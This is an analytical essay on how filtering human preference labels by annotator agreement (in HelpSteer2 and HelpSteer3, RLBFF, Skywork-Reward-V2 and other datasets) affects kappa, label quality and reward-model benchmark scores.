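
In HelpSteer2-Preference, NVIDIA dropped votes that neither response was valid and used the rest. In HelpSteer3-Preference, a single such vote removes the whole task. If four annotators choose 2, 2, 3 and "neither response is valid", the old rule gives a label of 2 and the new rule removes the task. Wang and colleagues present the new rule as following the earlier dataset and do not discuss the difference.

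The new rule is more likely to remove tasks with many annotators, because any one annotator can veto a task. If each annotator independently had a 5% chance of rejecting both responses, the rule would remove 14% of tasks with three annotators and 23% of tasks with five. It probably also removes difficult prompts more often than easy ones, since weak models are more likely to both fail on them.

The other change is that the 40,476 tasks include preferences of 0, unlike the 7,118 pairs of HelpSteer2-Preference. NVIDIA leaves these out when it trains reward models, but including them in the dataset makes it easier for other researchers to train on near-ties or study them.

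Wang and colleagues do not report how many tasks the filter removed this time. The prompts and responses come from a companion dataset of written feedback, whose released version has 40,821 samples. If NVIDIA had started with those samples, the filter would have removed less than 1% of the tasks. This seems too low, because the spread rule alone removed 10% in the earlier dataset, so the original pool was probably larger.

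### Does kappa show that the specialists agreed more?

Agreement is high in every part of HelpSteer3-Preference, though somewhat lower for multilingual tasks:

| Subset | Tasks | Weighted kappa | Standard deviation of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 0.896 | 2.042 |
| STEM (science and mathematics) | 4,918 | 0.894 | 2.056 |
| Code | 8,857 | 0.897 | 1.923 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 0.857 | 1.700 |
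| All | 40,476 | 0.890 | 1.950 |

A narrower range of labels lowers weighted kappa on its own, so the lower kappa for multilingual tasks does not necessarily mean that annotators disagreed more. For two annotators with the same distribution of scores, the squared difference expected by chance is twice the variance. The standard deviations in the table put this at about 8.3 for general tasks and 5.8 for multilingual ones. Multiplying by $1-\kappa_w$ gives an observed squared difference of about 0.87 for general tasks and 0.83 for multilingual ones. These figures are rough because individual annotations vary somewhat more than the final labels, but they suggest that the lower kappa mostly reflects milder judgments.

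The specialists' contribution is also hard to determine. Wang and colleagues attribute the high agreement to strict recruitment, quality control and filtering together, and give no kappa for the unfiltered annotations. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the filter alone raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.878. A final value of 0.89 could therefore come from specialists who agree very well, or from applying the same filter to annotations with ordinary disagreement.

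HelpSteer3-Preference also mismatches the sample count and kappa for the earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, which it lists with 9,125 samples and a kappa of 0.878. According to the earlier paper, kappa was 0.878 only after NVIDIA removed the zeros, which left 7,118 pairs. Since 78% of 9,125 is also 7,118, the larger number must include the zeros, and the matching kappa is 0.843. If the 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference includes zeros too, as the number of tasks suggests, kappa improved by about 0.05 between the datasets instead of 0.01.

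### Two vendors, two distributions

Scale AI supplied the annotators for the general, STEM and code tasks, and a company called Translated supplied those for the multilingual tasks. Scale AI's labels have two peaks, near −2 and +2, so its annotators usually said that one response was "better", whereas Translated's labels have a single peak near 0, like those in HelpSteer2-Preference.

Wang and colleagues suggest two explanations. Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments. Or the multilingual prompts may have been easier, since they came from ShareGPT and date from early 2023 or before, when ChatGPT was weaker. The general and STEM prompts came from WildChat-1M, a larger and more recent collection of conversations.

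Neither explanation works by itself, as one can see by putting the vendors and the prompts side by side:

| Data | Main source of prompts | Vendor | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | ShareGPT | Scale AI | one peak near 0 |
| General and STEM | WildChat-1M | Scale AI | two peaks |
| Code | ShareGPT | Scale AI | two peaks |
| Multilingual | ShareGPT | Translated | one peak near 0 |

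Scale AI's annotators produced both shapes, and so did prompts from ShareGPT. So the vendor can explain the difference only if Scale AI changed its training between the two projects, and easy prompts can explain it only if code is an exception, perhaps because one program often works when the other doesn't.

The filter may also contribute to the difference. Suppose three cautious annotators choose −1, 1 and 1. The task gets a preference of 0 and appears in the released data. Three bolder annotators with the same opinions might choose −2, 2 and 2, which gives a spread of 4, so NVIDIA removes the task. The filter therefore keeps disagreements among cautious annotators, which add to the peak in the middle, but removes those among bolder ones. A vendor that encourages strong judgments will appear to have fewer undecided tasks even if its annotators disagree just as often.

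### Consensus about reasons

A choice between two responses doesn't show what people liked about them, so NVIDIA had also collected written comments for HelpSteer3, with up to three annotators each writing a paragraph about a response. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, September 2025) turned these comments into training data for reward models that check one criterion, called a principle, at a time. Each principle has a yes-or-no answer, such as "accuracy of information: yes" or "code readability: no".

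The language model DeepSeek V3 extracted the principles from each comment and cited the words that supported them. Wang and colleagues removed 2.2% of the principles because the cited words did not plausibly come from the comment. They also removed "helpfulness" as a principle because it is an overall verdict and every comment began with one. Finally, they removed the 13.8% of principles that a response satisfied only in part.

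Wang and colleagues then applied a version of the HelpSteer2 filter. Ratings can be compared by subtraction, but annotators describe the same principle in different words, such as "accuracy" and "correctness", so they used an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, to measure how similar the principles were. They kept a principle only if every other annotator of that response had mentioned at least one principle with a cosine similarity to it above 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.) They had tried thresholds of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on examples, and found that 0.8 matched synonyms without requiring the same wording.

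Suppose three annotators comment on a response, and the extracted principles are these:

- first annotator: accuracy, clarity
- second annotator: correctness, brevity
- third annotator: accuracy of information, clarity

The filter keeps the three versions of accuracy because they match. It removes clarity because the second annotator did not mention it, and brevity because only the second annotator did.

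This filter is much stricter than the one for ratings. It cut about 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, or 33,000 after counting matching principles from the three annotators as one. Wang and colleagues accepted the loss because they had plenty of principles and wanted to avoid training on wrong ones. They report an average of 1.27 principles per comment, but this probably leaves out comments that lost all their principles. With 40,821 samples, two responses each and up to three comments per response, there could be about 245,000 comments, and 100,000 principles would average only 0.4 per comment. If so, roughly two thirds of the comments contributed no principles.

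The filter also counts an annotator's not mentioning a principle as disagreement. In the example, the second annotator may have found the response clear and seen no reason to say so. Every HelpSteer2 annotator had to rate the same five attributes, whereas people who write comments choose their own topics. The filter therefore keeps only the principles that several people mention independently. Clarity, accuracy and relevance are the most common of these. More specialised concerns are more likely to be removed, even if everyone would have agreed about them when asked.

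The rule compares the wording of principles, and Wang and colleagues do not mention requiring the yes-or-no answers to match. If they did not require this, a principle could pass when all three annotators agree that accuracy matters for a response but only two find the response accurate.

To check the extraction, three volunteers each reviewed 126 principles alongside the original comments. The majority agreed with the extracted principle and its answer in 88.9% of cases, although the volunteers agreed only moderately with each other (Fleiss' kappa of 0.447). This supports the step from comments to principles, but the check did not test the similarity threshold or whether the principles that failed the consensus filter were worse.

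Wang and colleagues also used a unanimity rule to build PrincipleBench, which tests whether reward models can follow a given principle. Three annotators had answered the same questions, such as whether a response contained repetitions. The test includes only answers on which all three agreed, and only pairs in which one response satisfied the principle and the other did not, leaving 487 items. Strict filtering is easier to defend in a test, where a wrong label penalises a correct model, but it also limits PrincipleBench to cases that people found clear.

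### Agreement between reward models

All these filters need several people to rate each item, which becomes very expensive for millions of pairs. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million pairs from public datasets. Many of the labels came from language models, and the team used reward models to decide which labels to trust.

At the start, human annotators still checked a set of pairs over eight rounds, following a detailed protocol. They could use search engines and language models but had to make the final judgment themselves. Language models labelled more pairs, with similar human-checked pairs as examples in their prompts. Liu and colleagues trained one reward model on the language models' labels and used the human-checked pairs to select its best version. They trained a second model, the "gold" model, only on human-checked pairs.

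In the large-scale stage, Liu and colleagues kept a pair if its original label agreed with the gold model and with either the other reward model or the language models acting as judges. A model agrees with a label if it scores the chosen response higher than the rejected one, by any margin. About 26 million of the 40 million pairs remained after the whole process. Liu and colleagues also tried reversing the labels of the discarded pairs and adding them back, but only for one experimental reward model.

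To test whether the filter agreed with people, they sampled pairs that it had kept and pairs whose labels it had reversed, and asked people to judge them. They repeated the test with two of their older reward models as filters:

| Models used as the filter | People agree with kept labels | People agree with reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Older model based on Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 57% |
| Older model based on Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 61% |
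| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| Best new model alone | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model alone | 84% | 88% |
| Best new model and gold model | 86% | 92% |

The combination that Liu and colleagues used does much better than the older models, but most of the improvement comes from the gold model. Requiring agreement with a second model adds 2 points for kept pairs and 4 for reversed ones. Requiring the two older models to agree doesn't help, probably because they have similar training data and make similar mistakes.

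Many kept pairs could still have bad labels. If the 86% result held for all 26 million, people would reject the label on about 3.6 million. Some of those would be pairs on which people disagree with one another. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, though on different and possibly harder comparisons.

This filter can't distinguish an error from an unusual preference. When three people judge a response, a two-to-one vote at least shows that one of them disagreed. A gold reward model gives only its own prediction, learned from earlier annotators' judgments. If someone sincerely prefers a short answer and the gold model has learned that people like long ones, the filter treats the label as wrong and discards it. If the developer reverses the label instead, the new reward model learns the opposite of what that person wanted, which is worse for them than having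 their opinion deleted.

### Simpler rules, and agreement with oneself

By 2026, some form of agreement filtering had become textbook advice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a standard recipe for training a reward model that includes getting three annotators per pair and discarding pairs with less than 70% agreement. With three annotators and two options, agreement can only be 67% or 100%, so the threshold requires unanimity. This gives the same result as the HelpSteer2-Preference filter for tasks with three annotations, without the complications of spread and rounding. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) likewise kept only pairs on which three annotators were unanimous in one version of its data for an experiment on how engaging responses are.

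Some datasets keep pairs with split votes. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, in which each pair has two expert and two crowdworker annotations and the official label follows the majority.

Filtering by agreement makes less sense when the question is personal. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), a study of how language models should use what they remember about a user, participants chose the answer they would rather receive themselves. The study removed 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour, which left 821 from 87 people. It did not remove anyone for disagreeing with the others.

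Instead, they measured whether people agreed with themselves. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, though with such a small sample the true figure could easily be 10 points higher or lower. Consistency was poor when people had originally called a response "slightly better", so the researchers tested models only on pairs with a "much better" judgment. Like NVIDIA's removal of zeros, this excludes close calls, but the reason is that one person's answer is unstable, not that several people disagreed.

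The table compares these filters with the original, which Wang and colleagues built for HelpSteer2. Where a developer reports only the counts before and after filtering, the share removed is calculated from those counts.

| Dataset | Annotators | Rule | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 3 per task, or 5 if helpfulness ratings differ by more than 2 | Keep the three closest annotations; remove the task if their helpfulness spread is above 2 | About 10% of samples; about half of all annotations, including other checks |
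| HelpSteer2-Preference | 3 to 5 per task | Keep the three closest; remove the task if their spread is above 2 or their mean rounds to 0 | 10% of tasks, then 22% of the rest (about 30% in total) |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 3 to 5 per task | As above, but one "neither response is valid" vote removes the task, and tasks that round to 0 stay in the release | Not reported |
| RLBFF principles | Up to 3 comments per response | Keep a principle if every other annotator mentions one with a similarity above 0.8 | About 92% of principles |
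| Skywork-Reward-V2, large-scale stage | None; reward models and language models judge | Keep a pair if its label agrees with the gold model and one other judge | About 35% of pairs, over the whole process |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 1 per judgment | Remove incomplete pairs and careless work; test only on "much better" judgments | About 16% of judgments, before the restriction to "much better" |

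## Does higher agreement after filtering mean better labels?

Higher agreement after filtering does not show that the labels are better. NVIDIA measured weighted kappa on annotations that it had kept because they agreed, so kappa would almost certainly have risen even if the labels had not improved. Checking for improvement requires evidence that was not used in the filtering, such as another annotator's rating, an expert's label or a second judgment from the same person.

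### Filtering random ratings

Suppose three annotators ignore the responses and pick scores from 0 to 4 at random, with equal probability. Their ratings contain no information about helpfulness, and weighted kappa is 0. The last step of the HelpSteer2 filter would then remove any task whose highest and lowest ratings differ by more than 2. The calculation below is not from NVIDIA's papers, but anyone can check it by counting the possible combinations of ratings.

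There are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible sets of three ratings. The last column is the mean squared difference between pairs of ratings. For example, ratings of 0, 0 and 1 give squared differences of 0, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.67.

| Spread | Number of sets | Result | Mean squared difference between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | kept | 0 |
| 1 | 24 | kept | 0.67 |
| 2 | 36 | kept | 2.33 |
| 3 | 36 | removed | 5.11 |
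| 4 | 24 | removed | 9.00 |

The filter keeps 65 of the 125 sets, or 52%. Their mean squared difference is 100/65, about 1.54, compared with 4 for all 125 sets. The difference expected by chance falls too, because the remaining ratings are more often near the middle of the scale, but it falls only to 200/65, about 3.08. Weighted kappa is therefore

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{100/65}{200/65} = 0.5$$

Filtering has raised kappa from 0 to 0.5, but the labels are as random as before. Requiring both responses in a task to pass the filter would leave only 27% of the tasks, again with a kappa of 0.5.

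The effect is even larger for choices between two responses. The HelpSteer2-Preference filter keeps a task with three annotators only if all three favour the same response. If the annotators choose at random from the six points of the scale (−3 to +3 without zero), 54 of the 216 possible combinations, or 25%, pass the filter. In the tasks that pass, the mean squared difference between two annotators' ratings is 4/3, compared with 28/3 expected by chance, so weighted kappa is $1 - 1/7 \approx 0.86$. NVIDIA reported 0.878 for its real data.

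The calculation shows only that a high kappa after filtering is weak evidence of good labels, not that NVIDIA's annotators chose at random. Before filtering, kappa was 0.489 for their choices and 0.465 for their first helpfulness ratings, both well above 0. About 70% of the preference tasks also remained after filtering. Random choices would have left only about 40%, even if a fifth of the tasks had five annotators and so nearly always passed. Kappa before filtering and the share of tasks removed are more informative than kappa after filtering.

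Other fields have the same problem. *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a project on reflective writing in which the annotators' initial kappas ranged from 0.10 to 0.51. The researchers selected the sentences on which a majority agreed, had their two most consistent annotators settle the remaining disagreements, and then reported kappas of 0.35 to 0.67. Someone who saw only the later figures would think the categories were easier to apply than they were.

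Selecting for disagreement can also mislead. In a dataset made up of items on which annotators had split three to two, certain logical words were associated with more disagreement. *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (2026) re-examined this pattern and found that it did not hold in data not selected by agreement.

### Asking someone who took no part in the selection

One way around the circularity is to set aside an annotation before filtering and compare it with the filtered label afterwards. With random ratings, the extra annotation would have a kappa of 0 with the label, so this test would expose the problem immediately. With real ratings, it can answer two questions:

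- Is the extra rating closer to the label on tasks the filter keeps than on tasks it removes? If so, the filter is finding tasks with more predictable labels.
- On the same tasks, is the extra rating closer to the mean of the three closest annotations or to the mean of all of them? This shows whether discarding outliers helps.

For example, if the ratings are 0, 0, 1, 4 and 4, the filter gives a label of 0.33 instead of the mean of 1.8. If the two people who gave a 4 were careless, a careful sixth person should give a score near 0. If they represent a common opinion, a sixth person has a good chance of giving a 4 too, and 1.8 is the better prediction on average. Someone could run this test on the individual HelpSteer2 annotations that Zhang and colleagues released.

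*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) used a similar method to test whether a language model could replace a human annotator in judging which of two arguments was more persuasive. The researchers removed one annotator at a time and checked whether the model agreed with the remaining annotators at least as often as the removed annotator did. It did in 84.1% of comparisons. The human annotators agreed with each other only 56.0% of the time, hardly better than chance, but the model matched their majority vote 72.0% of the time. A majority vote can therefore contain useful information even when agreement is very low.

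Another independent check is whether a filter removes annotators known to have done bad work. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two datasets that still included answers from annotators whom separate quality checks had identified as spammers. In one, 123 people, 19 of them spammers, rated 350 items for harmful language. In the other, 207 crowdworkers, 40 of them spammers, answered 16 questions about their experience of crowdwork. The researchers ranked annotators by their average Cohen's kappa with everyone else and removed those at the bottom. They also tested two more elaborate methods, MACE and CrowdTruth.

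None of the methods did well. In the survey of crowdworkers, they never classified annotators more accurately than treating everyone as honest did. In the harmful-language data, kappa and MACE helped a little, but only when they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, and they worked best at 2 to 4%. Treating everyone as honest is already right for 85% of annotators in that data, so it is hard to beat. As Fleisig and colleagues removed more people, the average labels eventually moved away from those of the honest annotators, because the methods were removing honest people who disagreed with the majority.

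Many spammers gave answers similar to everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. This is a problem for a filter based on agreement. If most responses deserve a 3, an annotator who gives every response a 3 without reading it will often agree with the others, while a careful annotator who notices a factual error and gives a 1 will not.

Both datasets record opinions, and an agreement filter may work better on questions with a correct answer. The results are still relevant to HelpSteer2 because Scale AI removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others, and nobody outside the project knows how many of the removed annotators were careless.

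### Agreeing for a bad reason

Adding another annotator doesn't reveal a mistake that every annotator makes. The usual example is favoring long responses, which look thorough and are often more helpful, so a busy annotator may use length as a shortcut. If one response answers a question correctly in a sentence and another answers it wrongly in four confidently written paragraphs, three annotators who don't check the facts may all prefer the second. A fourth annotator from the same pool would probably prefer it too.

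Whether filtering helps depends on whether annotators make their mistakes independently. Suppose each annotator picks the better response 80% of the time, independently of the others. The majority of three is then right 90% of the time overall and 98% of the time when all three agree, so removing the tasks on which they split gives much cleaner labels.

Now suppose the worse response is longer, and each annotator wrongly prefers it 80% of the time because of its length. All three would still agree on 52% of tasks, as before, but filtering for agreement would raise the error rate from 90% to 98%. Because the agreement rate is the same in both cases, a developer can't tell from it alone which kind of task they have.

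*WordNet-feelings* (2018), a project that classified word meanings by the feelings they describe, cites an earlier warning by Reidsma and Carletta that consistent bias among annotators can skew a dataset even if kappa measures agreement reliably. The project therefore re-annotated every case in which annotators had agreed that a word did not describe a feeling, because they were especially likely to agree on that answer by chance. HelpSteer2, by contrast, adds annotators when the first three disagree and accepts their ratings without further checks when they agree.

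It is unclear how much response length influenced the ratings in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.08 between length and helpfulness, down from 0.20 in the original HelpSteer, so annotators did not generally reward long responses. Padding could still have misled every annotator on some tasks if a preference for shorter responses on other tasks offset the effect in the overall correlation.

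Some evidence also links agreement to careful work. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) studied how people read responses before choosing between them. Annotators who agreed with each other were more likely to have reread the text, while those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the responses, which the researchers interpret as indecision. This suggests that agreement filtering removes some careless judgments along with some sincere judgments between closely matched responses.

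Expert labels can reveal shared mistakes, provided the experts check what the annotators missed. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of how language models judge their own answers, measured its ordinary annotators' accuracy against labels from a separate, more expert team on 210 randomly chosen items. It also included deliberately damaged responses that should have received low scores. If three annotators all rated a damaged response highly, these checks would catch the mistake, whereas their agreement would make the ratings look more reliable.

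*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared specially trained, highly educated annotators with an external group on 209 pairs of responses. The groups agreed on 70% of pairs and preferred opposite responses on 4.5%. On the other 25.5%, one group called the responses equal and the other preferred one. Most of the disagreement was therefore about whether either response was better, and a filter that removes near-ties would probably remove many of these pairs.

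Stiennon and colleagues compared majority votes with their own judgments of summaries. That comparison is better evidence for combining annotations than any rise in kappa. Scale AI's reviews of the HelpSteer2 ratings may also have caught some mistakes that annotators shared, but they aren't an independent test, because low agreement was one reason for removing annotators.

### Asking the same person again

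Repeating a question shows whether an annotator has a stable opinion at all. In the three-day retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the result depended on how strongly the ten participants had felt the first time:

| Original judgment | Same response preferred again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The study is too small to show convincingly that stronger preferences are more stable, though the idea is plausible. A 15-point gap between groups of 46 and 29 comparisons could easily arise by chance, and one or two erratic participants could account for much of it. The scale also included "about the same", so some of the 24 changed judgments may have moved to a tie instead of reversing.

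Ignoring ties, suppose each judgment independently matches a person's settled preference with probability $q$. The person then chooses the same response twice with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which is 0.68 when $q = 0.8$. So if the 68% figure is roughly right, two people with identical settled preferences would also agree only about 68% of the time. If the participants' settled preferences were identical, a filter would work very well, as in the earlier example with independent mistakes. But the retest can't show whether they were, and there was no reason for them to be, because participants in this study judged responses based on their own memories.

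Other judgments are much more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a delay with the order reversed. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original. Staying within one point is an easier test, since a one-point change on a preference scale can turn "slightly better" into "about the same". People probably also find it easier to judge similarity than to decide which answer they would rather receive.

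### What happens when developers exclude inconsistent annotators?

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should find out whether annotations express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. People often answer survey questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot that depends on the wording. The researchers looked for both problems in two existing datasets.

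In the first dataset, PRISM, people rated chatbot responses on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone had rated the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart, with an average difference of 35. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to a routine reply to "Hello". The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the annotator probably had no real preference, and that in 14 the annotator had constructed one on the spot. For example, someone gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

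The researchers selected these 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the cases show that instability exists but not how common it is. An appendix reports instability in about 55% of comparable pairs in PRISM, but the researchers matched the pairs by how similar their prompts were, apparently without requiring the responses to be the same. It isn't inconsistent to give different scores to two different answers to the same question.

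The other dataset was PluriHarms. To build it, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of similar prompts:

- For three pairs that they considered equivalent, 16.7% of 281 comparisons differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems a 100 and a 0.
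- For four pairs in which one prompt should have been worse, 7.9% of 392 comparisons went the wrong way by more than 15 points.

One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some of those decisions are debatable. Ratings for the two reactor prompts differed by 15 points on average, so annotators as a group may have seen a real difference between them.

To see how inconsistent annotators affect the final labels, the researchers then used another measure. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random prompts:

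$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within a theme}}{\text{average variance in random sets of their ratings of the same size}}$$

An inconsistency value near 1 means that the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the rest, so removing the less consistent half makes the labels stricter as well as less variable. If inconsistency were only random noise, the two groups should have had about the same average.

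According to the abstract, filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but the counts in an appendix don't quite support this. Keeping only the more consistent half of annotators changes the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. Keeping only the less consistent half changes it on another 11. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the abstract's figure probably combines the results of two opposite filters. The better estimate for excluding inconsistent annotators is about 11%.

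Even this figure may be high for ordinary data, because Li and colleagues aimed for 64% of their prompts to be near the middle of the harm scale, where a small change in the panel can reverse the majority. Excluding the more consistent half also changed 11 verdicts, so some of the 17 changes may come from halving the panel alone.

A bigger problem is that the measure of inconsistency can count sensible distinctions between prompts against an annotator. Suppose an annotator gives a 10 to a question about how a school records grades and a 60 to a request for pupils' personal details. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as the sensible response in their comparison of similar prompts, but if both prompts belong to the privacy theme, the difference adds to the annotator's inconsistency. Someone who gives everything in the theme a 90 would look more consistent and would also have higher harm ratings.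 This could explain part of the 13-point gap, so the result doesn't show that the annotators left after filtering are better judges.

The researchers warn that using their measures to filter responses can discard valid signal along with noise, and they think filtering works best when the problems are limited to identifiable annotators or items. In PluriHarms, demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so developers could not screen for it in advance. The researchers also note that consistency doesn't guarantee validity, because an annotator may consistently take "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something else. Instead of deleting less consistent annotations, they suggest giving them less weight in training.

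They recommend that developers at least repeat about 5% of items. For HelpSteer2, this would have added roughly 6,400 annotations to the original 128,000 or so.

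## Does filtering by agreement produce a better reward model?

Filtering by agreement may improve a reward model a little, but the evidence is limited. NVIDIA's reward model scored 1.4 points lower on RewardBench when the company relaxed the HelpSteer2-Preference filter. Meta found almost no difference when it trained reward models for engaging conversation on unanimous labels, and a study that compared majority votes with individual annotations also found very little difference.

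### NVIDIA's test

In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues retrained their best reward model on less filtered data. The model is Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, trained first to predict the helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2 and then on the annotators' choices with the version of the Bradley-Terry loss that gives strong preferences more weight.

The researchers relaxed the filter in two steps. First, they restored the roughly 10% of tasks that the filter removes because their ratings vary widely. Then they also used all of each task's annotations (up to five) instead of the closest three. The table gives the RewardBench scores and three other results from the same paper that help interpret them. The overall score is the average of the four category scores.

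| Second stage of training | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full filter | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| Tasks with a wide spread put back | 92.7 | 97.8 | 84.2 | 94.2 | 94.6 |
| The same, with all annotations | 92.3 | 98.6 | 82.2 | 93.2 | 95.0 |
| No second stage | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Full filter, without 42 prompts that overlap with RewardBench | 93.3 | 97.5 | 85.3 | 94.3 | 96.1 |
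| Full filter, ordinary Bradley-Terry loss | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a smaller, cleaner dataset trains better reward models than a larger, noisier one. Relaxing the filter raises the error rate from 6.3% to 7.7%, so on these figures the filter prevents almost a fifth of the mistakes.

The Chat-Hard scores are the best evidence for the researchers' conclusion. They consider this category closest to what their annotators did, and the score falls at both steps. The other categories show a less consistent pattern. Chat is highest with the least filtering. Reasoning falls by 2.1 points at the first step, more than half of the overall loss, and then recovers slightly. Much of this category is code, which NVIDIA had excluded from HelpSteer2, so cleaner labels could help there only indirectly.

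The model scored 93.0 before the second stage. Training on the filtered preferences raised the score to 93.7, while the less filtered versions lowered it to 92.7 and 92.3. If these differences are real, training on the less filtered preferences was worse than skipping the second stage. But the first stage apparently used filtered ratings in every case, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer filtered nothing.

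It is also unclear which filter the researchers relaxed. They refer to tasks with a wide spread in helpfulness in their table, but only to spread in the text. NVIDIA's filters for ratings and for preferences each removed about 10%, so the size doesn't settle it. They probably meant the preference filter, since the passage is about preparing the preference data.

### Could the difference be chance?

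Wang and colleagues report one score for each version, with no repeated runs. For each version, they tried three learning rates, tested up to four checkpoints (saved copies of the model) per learning rate, and reported the highest RewardBench score, so each reported score is the best of up to 12. Choosing by the test score inflates every score, so it does not by itself favour the filter. But they used the fully filtered model as their baseline because it was the best they had trained, apart from a version they improved by extrapolating its weights. The best of several results usually owes something to luck, so a second run of that model would probably score lower.

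They did run it again with almost the same data. After submitting the paper, they learned that 42 of their prompts shared a seven-word sequence with a RewardBench prompt. They removed these prompts, trained again and got 93.3, a drop of 0.4 points. They argue that their model could not have memorised any answers, because many of the overlaps were stock role-play openings and the responses came from different models. If that is right, most of the drop must come from ordinary variation between runs. They describe this result as not very different from the original, yet they attribute an equal drop, from 92.7 to 92.3, to using all the annotations.

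If 93.3 is the fairer baseline, putting back the disputed tasks lowers the score by 0.6 points, and both steps together lower it by 1.0. Given the size of RewardBench, a score near 94 has a standard error of at least 0.4 points. Comparing two models on the same items is somewhat more precise, because they fail on many of the same ones. The combined effect of the two steps is therefore probably real, at least on this benchmark, but the effect of the second step alone is too small to distinguish from chance.

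The first step, a full point, is surprisingly large for the amount of data involved. The filter removed about 1,000 tasks because their annotations varied too widely, and the training loss gives such tasks little weight, since the aggregated preference is usually weak when annotators disagree about the direction. For example, annotations of −1, 2 and 3 average 1.33, which rounds to 1 and gets the lowest weight, while −1, −1 and 2 average 0, so the task has no effect. If the researchers calculated the labels in their usual way, the restored tasks carried less than a tenth of the total training weight. They may still have done some damage, since their labels are the least reliable.

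For the same reason, the experiment doesn't test NVIDIA's removal of tasks whose preference rounds to 0. Those tasks would have had no effect under this loss anyway.

The difference in learning rates does not explain the gap. The model that scored 92.7 used a rate three times the fully filtered model's, but the researchers reported each model's score at whichever rate worked best, so the first model would have scored no higher at the lower rate.

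The choice of loss matters about as much as the filter. With the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, a reward model trained on the fully filtered data also scores 92.7, so a developer who used that loss could lose the whole benefit of removing disputed tasks.

Removing 1,000 tasks at random several times would have been a useful comparison, because it would have shown how much the score varies when a tenth of the tasks changes and whether the filtered model's score falls outside that range. The smaller size of the filtered dataset is unlikely to explain the model's higher score, since having less data does not normally improve a model.

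### A benchmark near its ceiling

NVIDIA researchers stopped using RewardBench in 2025. In the HelpSteer3-Preference paper, Wang and colleagues say it is no longer relevant for evaluating the best recent reward models, some of which score above 95%. They also describe two artefacts in the benchmark. In mathematics items, the correct response puts its answer in a box and the wrong one puts it after "# Answer", so a model can pass by scoring boxed answers higher. In some Chat-Hard items, the preference labels come from GPT-4, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's judgments.

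These artefacts affect Reasoning and Chat-Hard, the two categories that account for about nine tenths of the filter's benefit in the earlier test. The benefit may still be real, since there is no obvious reason why training on human choices would make a model favour boxes or share GPT-4's preferences. But Wang and colleagues don't break down the filter's effect within each category, so readers can't check whether it appears on the items that humans labelled.

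The released version of the fully filtered model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, performs very differently on other tests:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| RewardBench | 94.1% |
| RM-Bench, all items | 70.7% |
| RM-Bench, hard items | 48.0% |
| JudgeBench | 66.9% |
| Individual human annotations in MultiPref | 63.8% |

The model scores slightly below chance on the hard items of RM-Bench, where the wrong response is longer or more elaborately formatted than the right one. Careful filtering therefore did not stop style from misleading it. The last figure comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tested the model on MultiPref, where no model could score 100% because the annotators often contradict one another.

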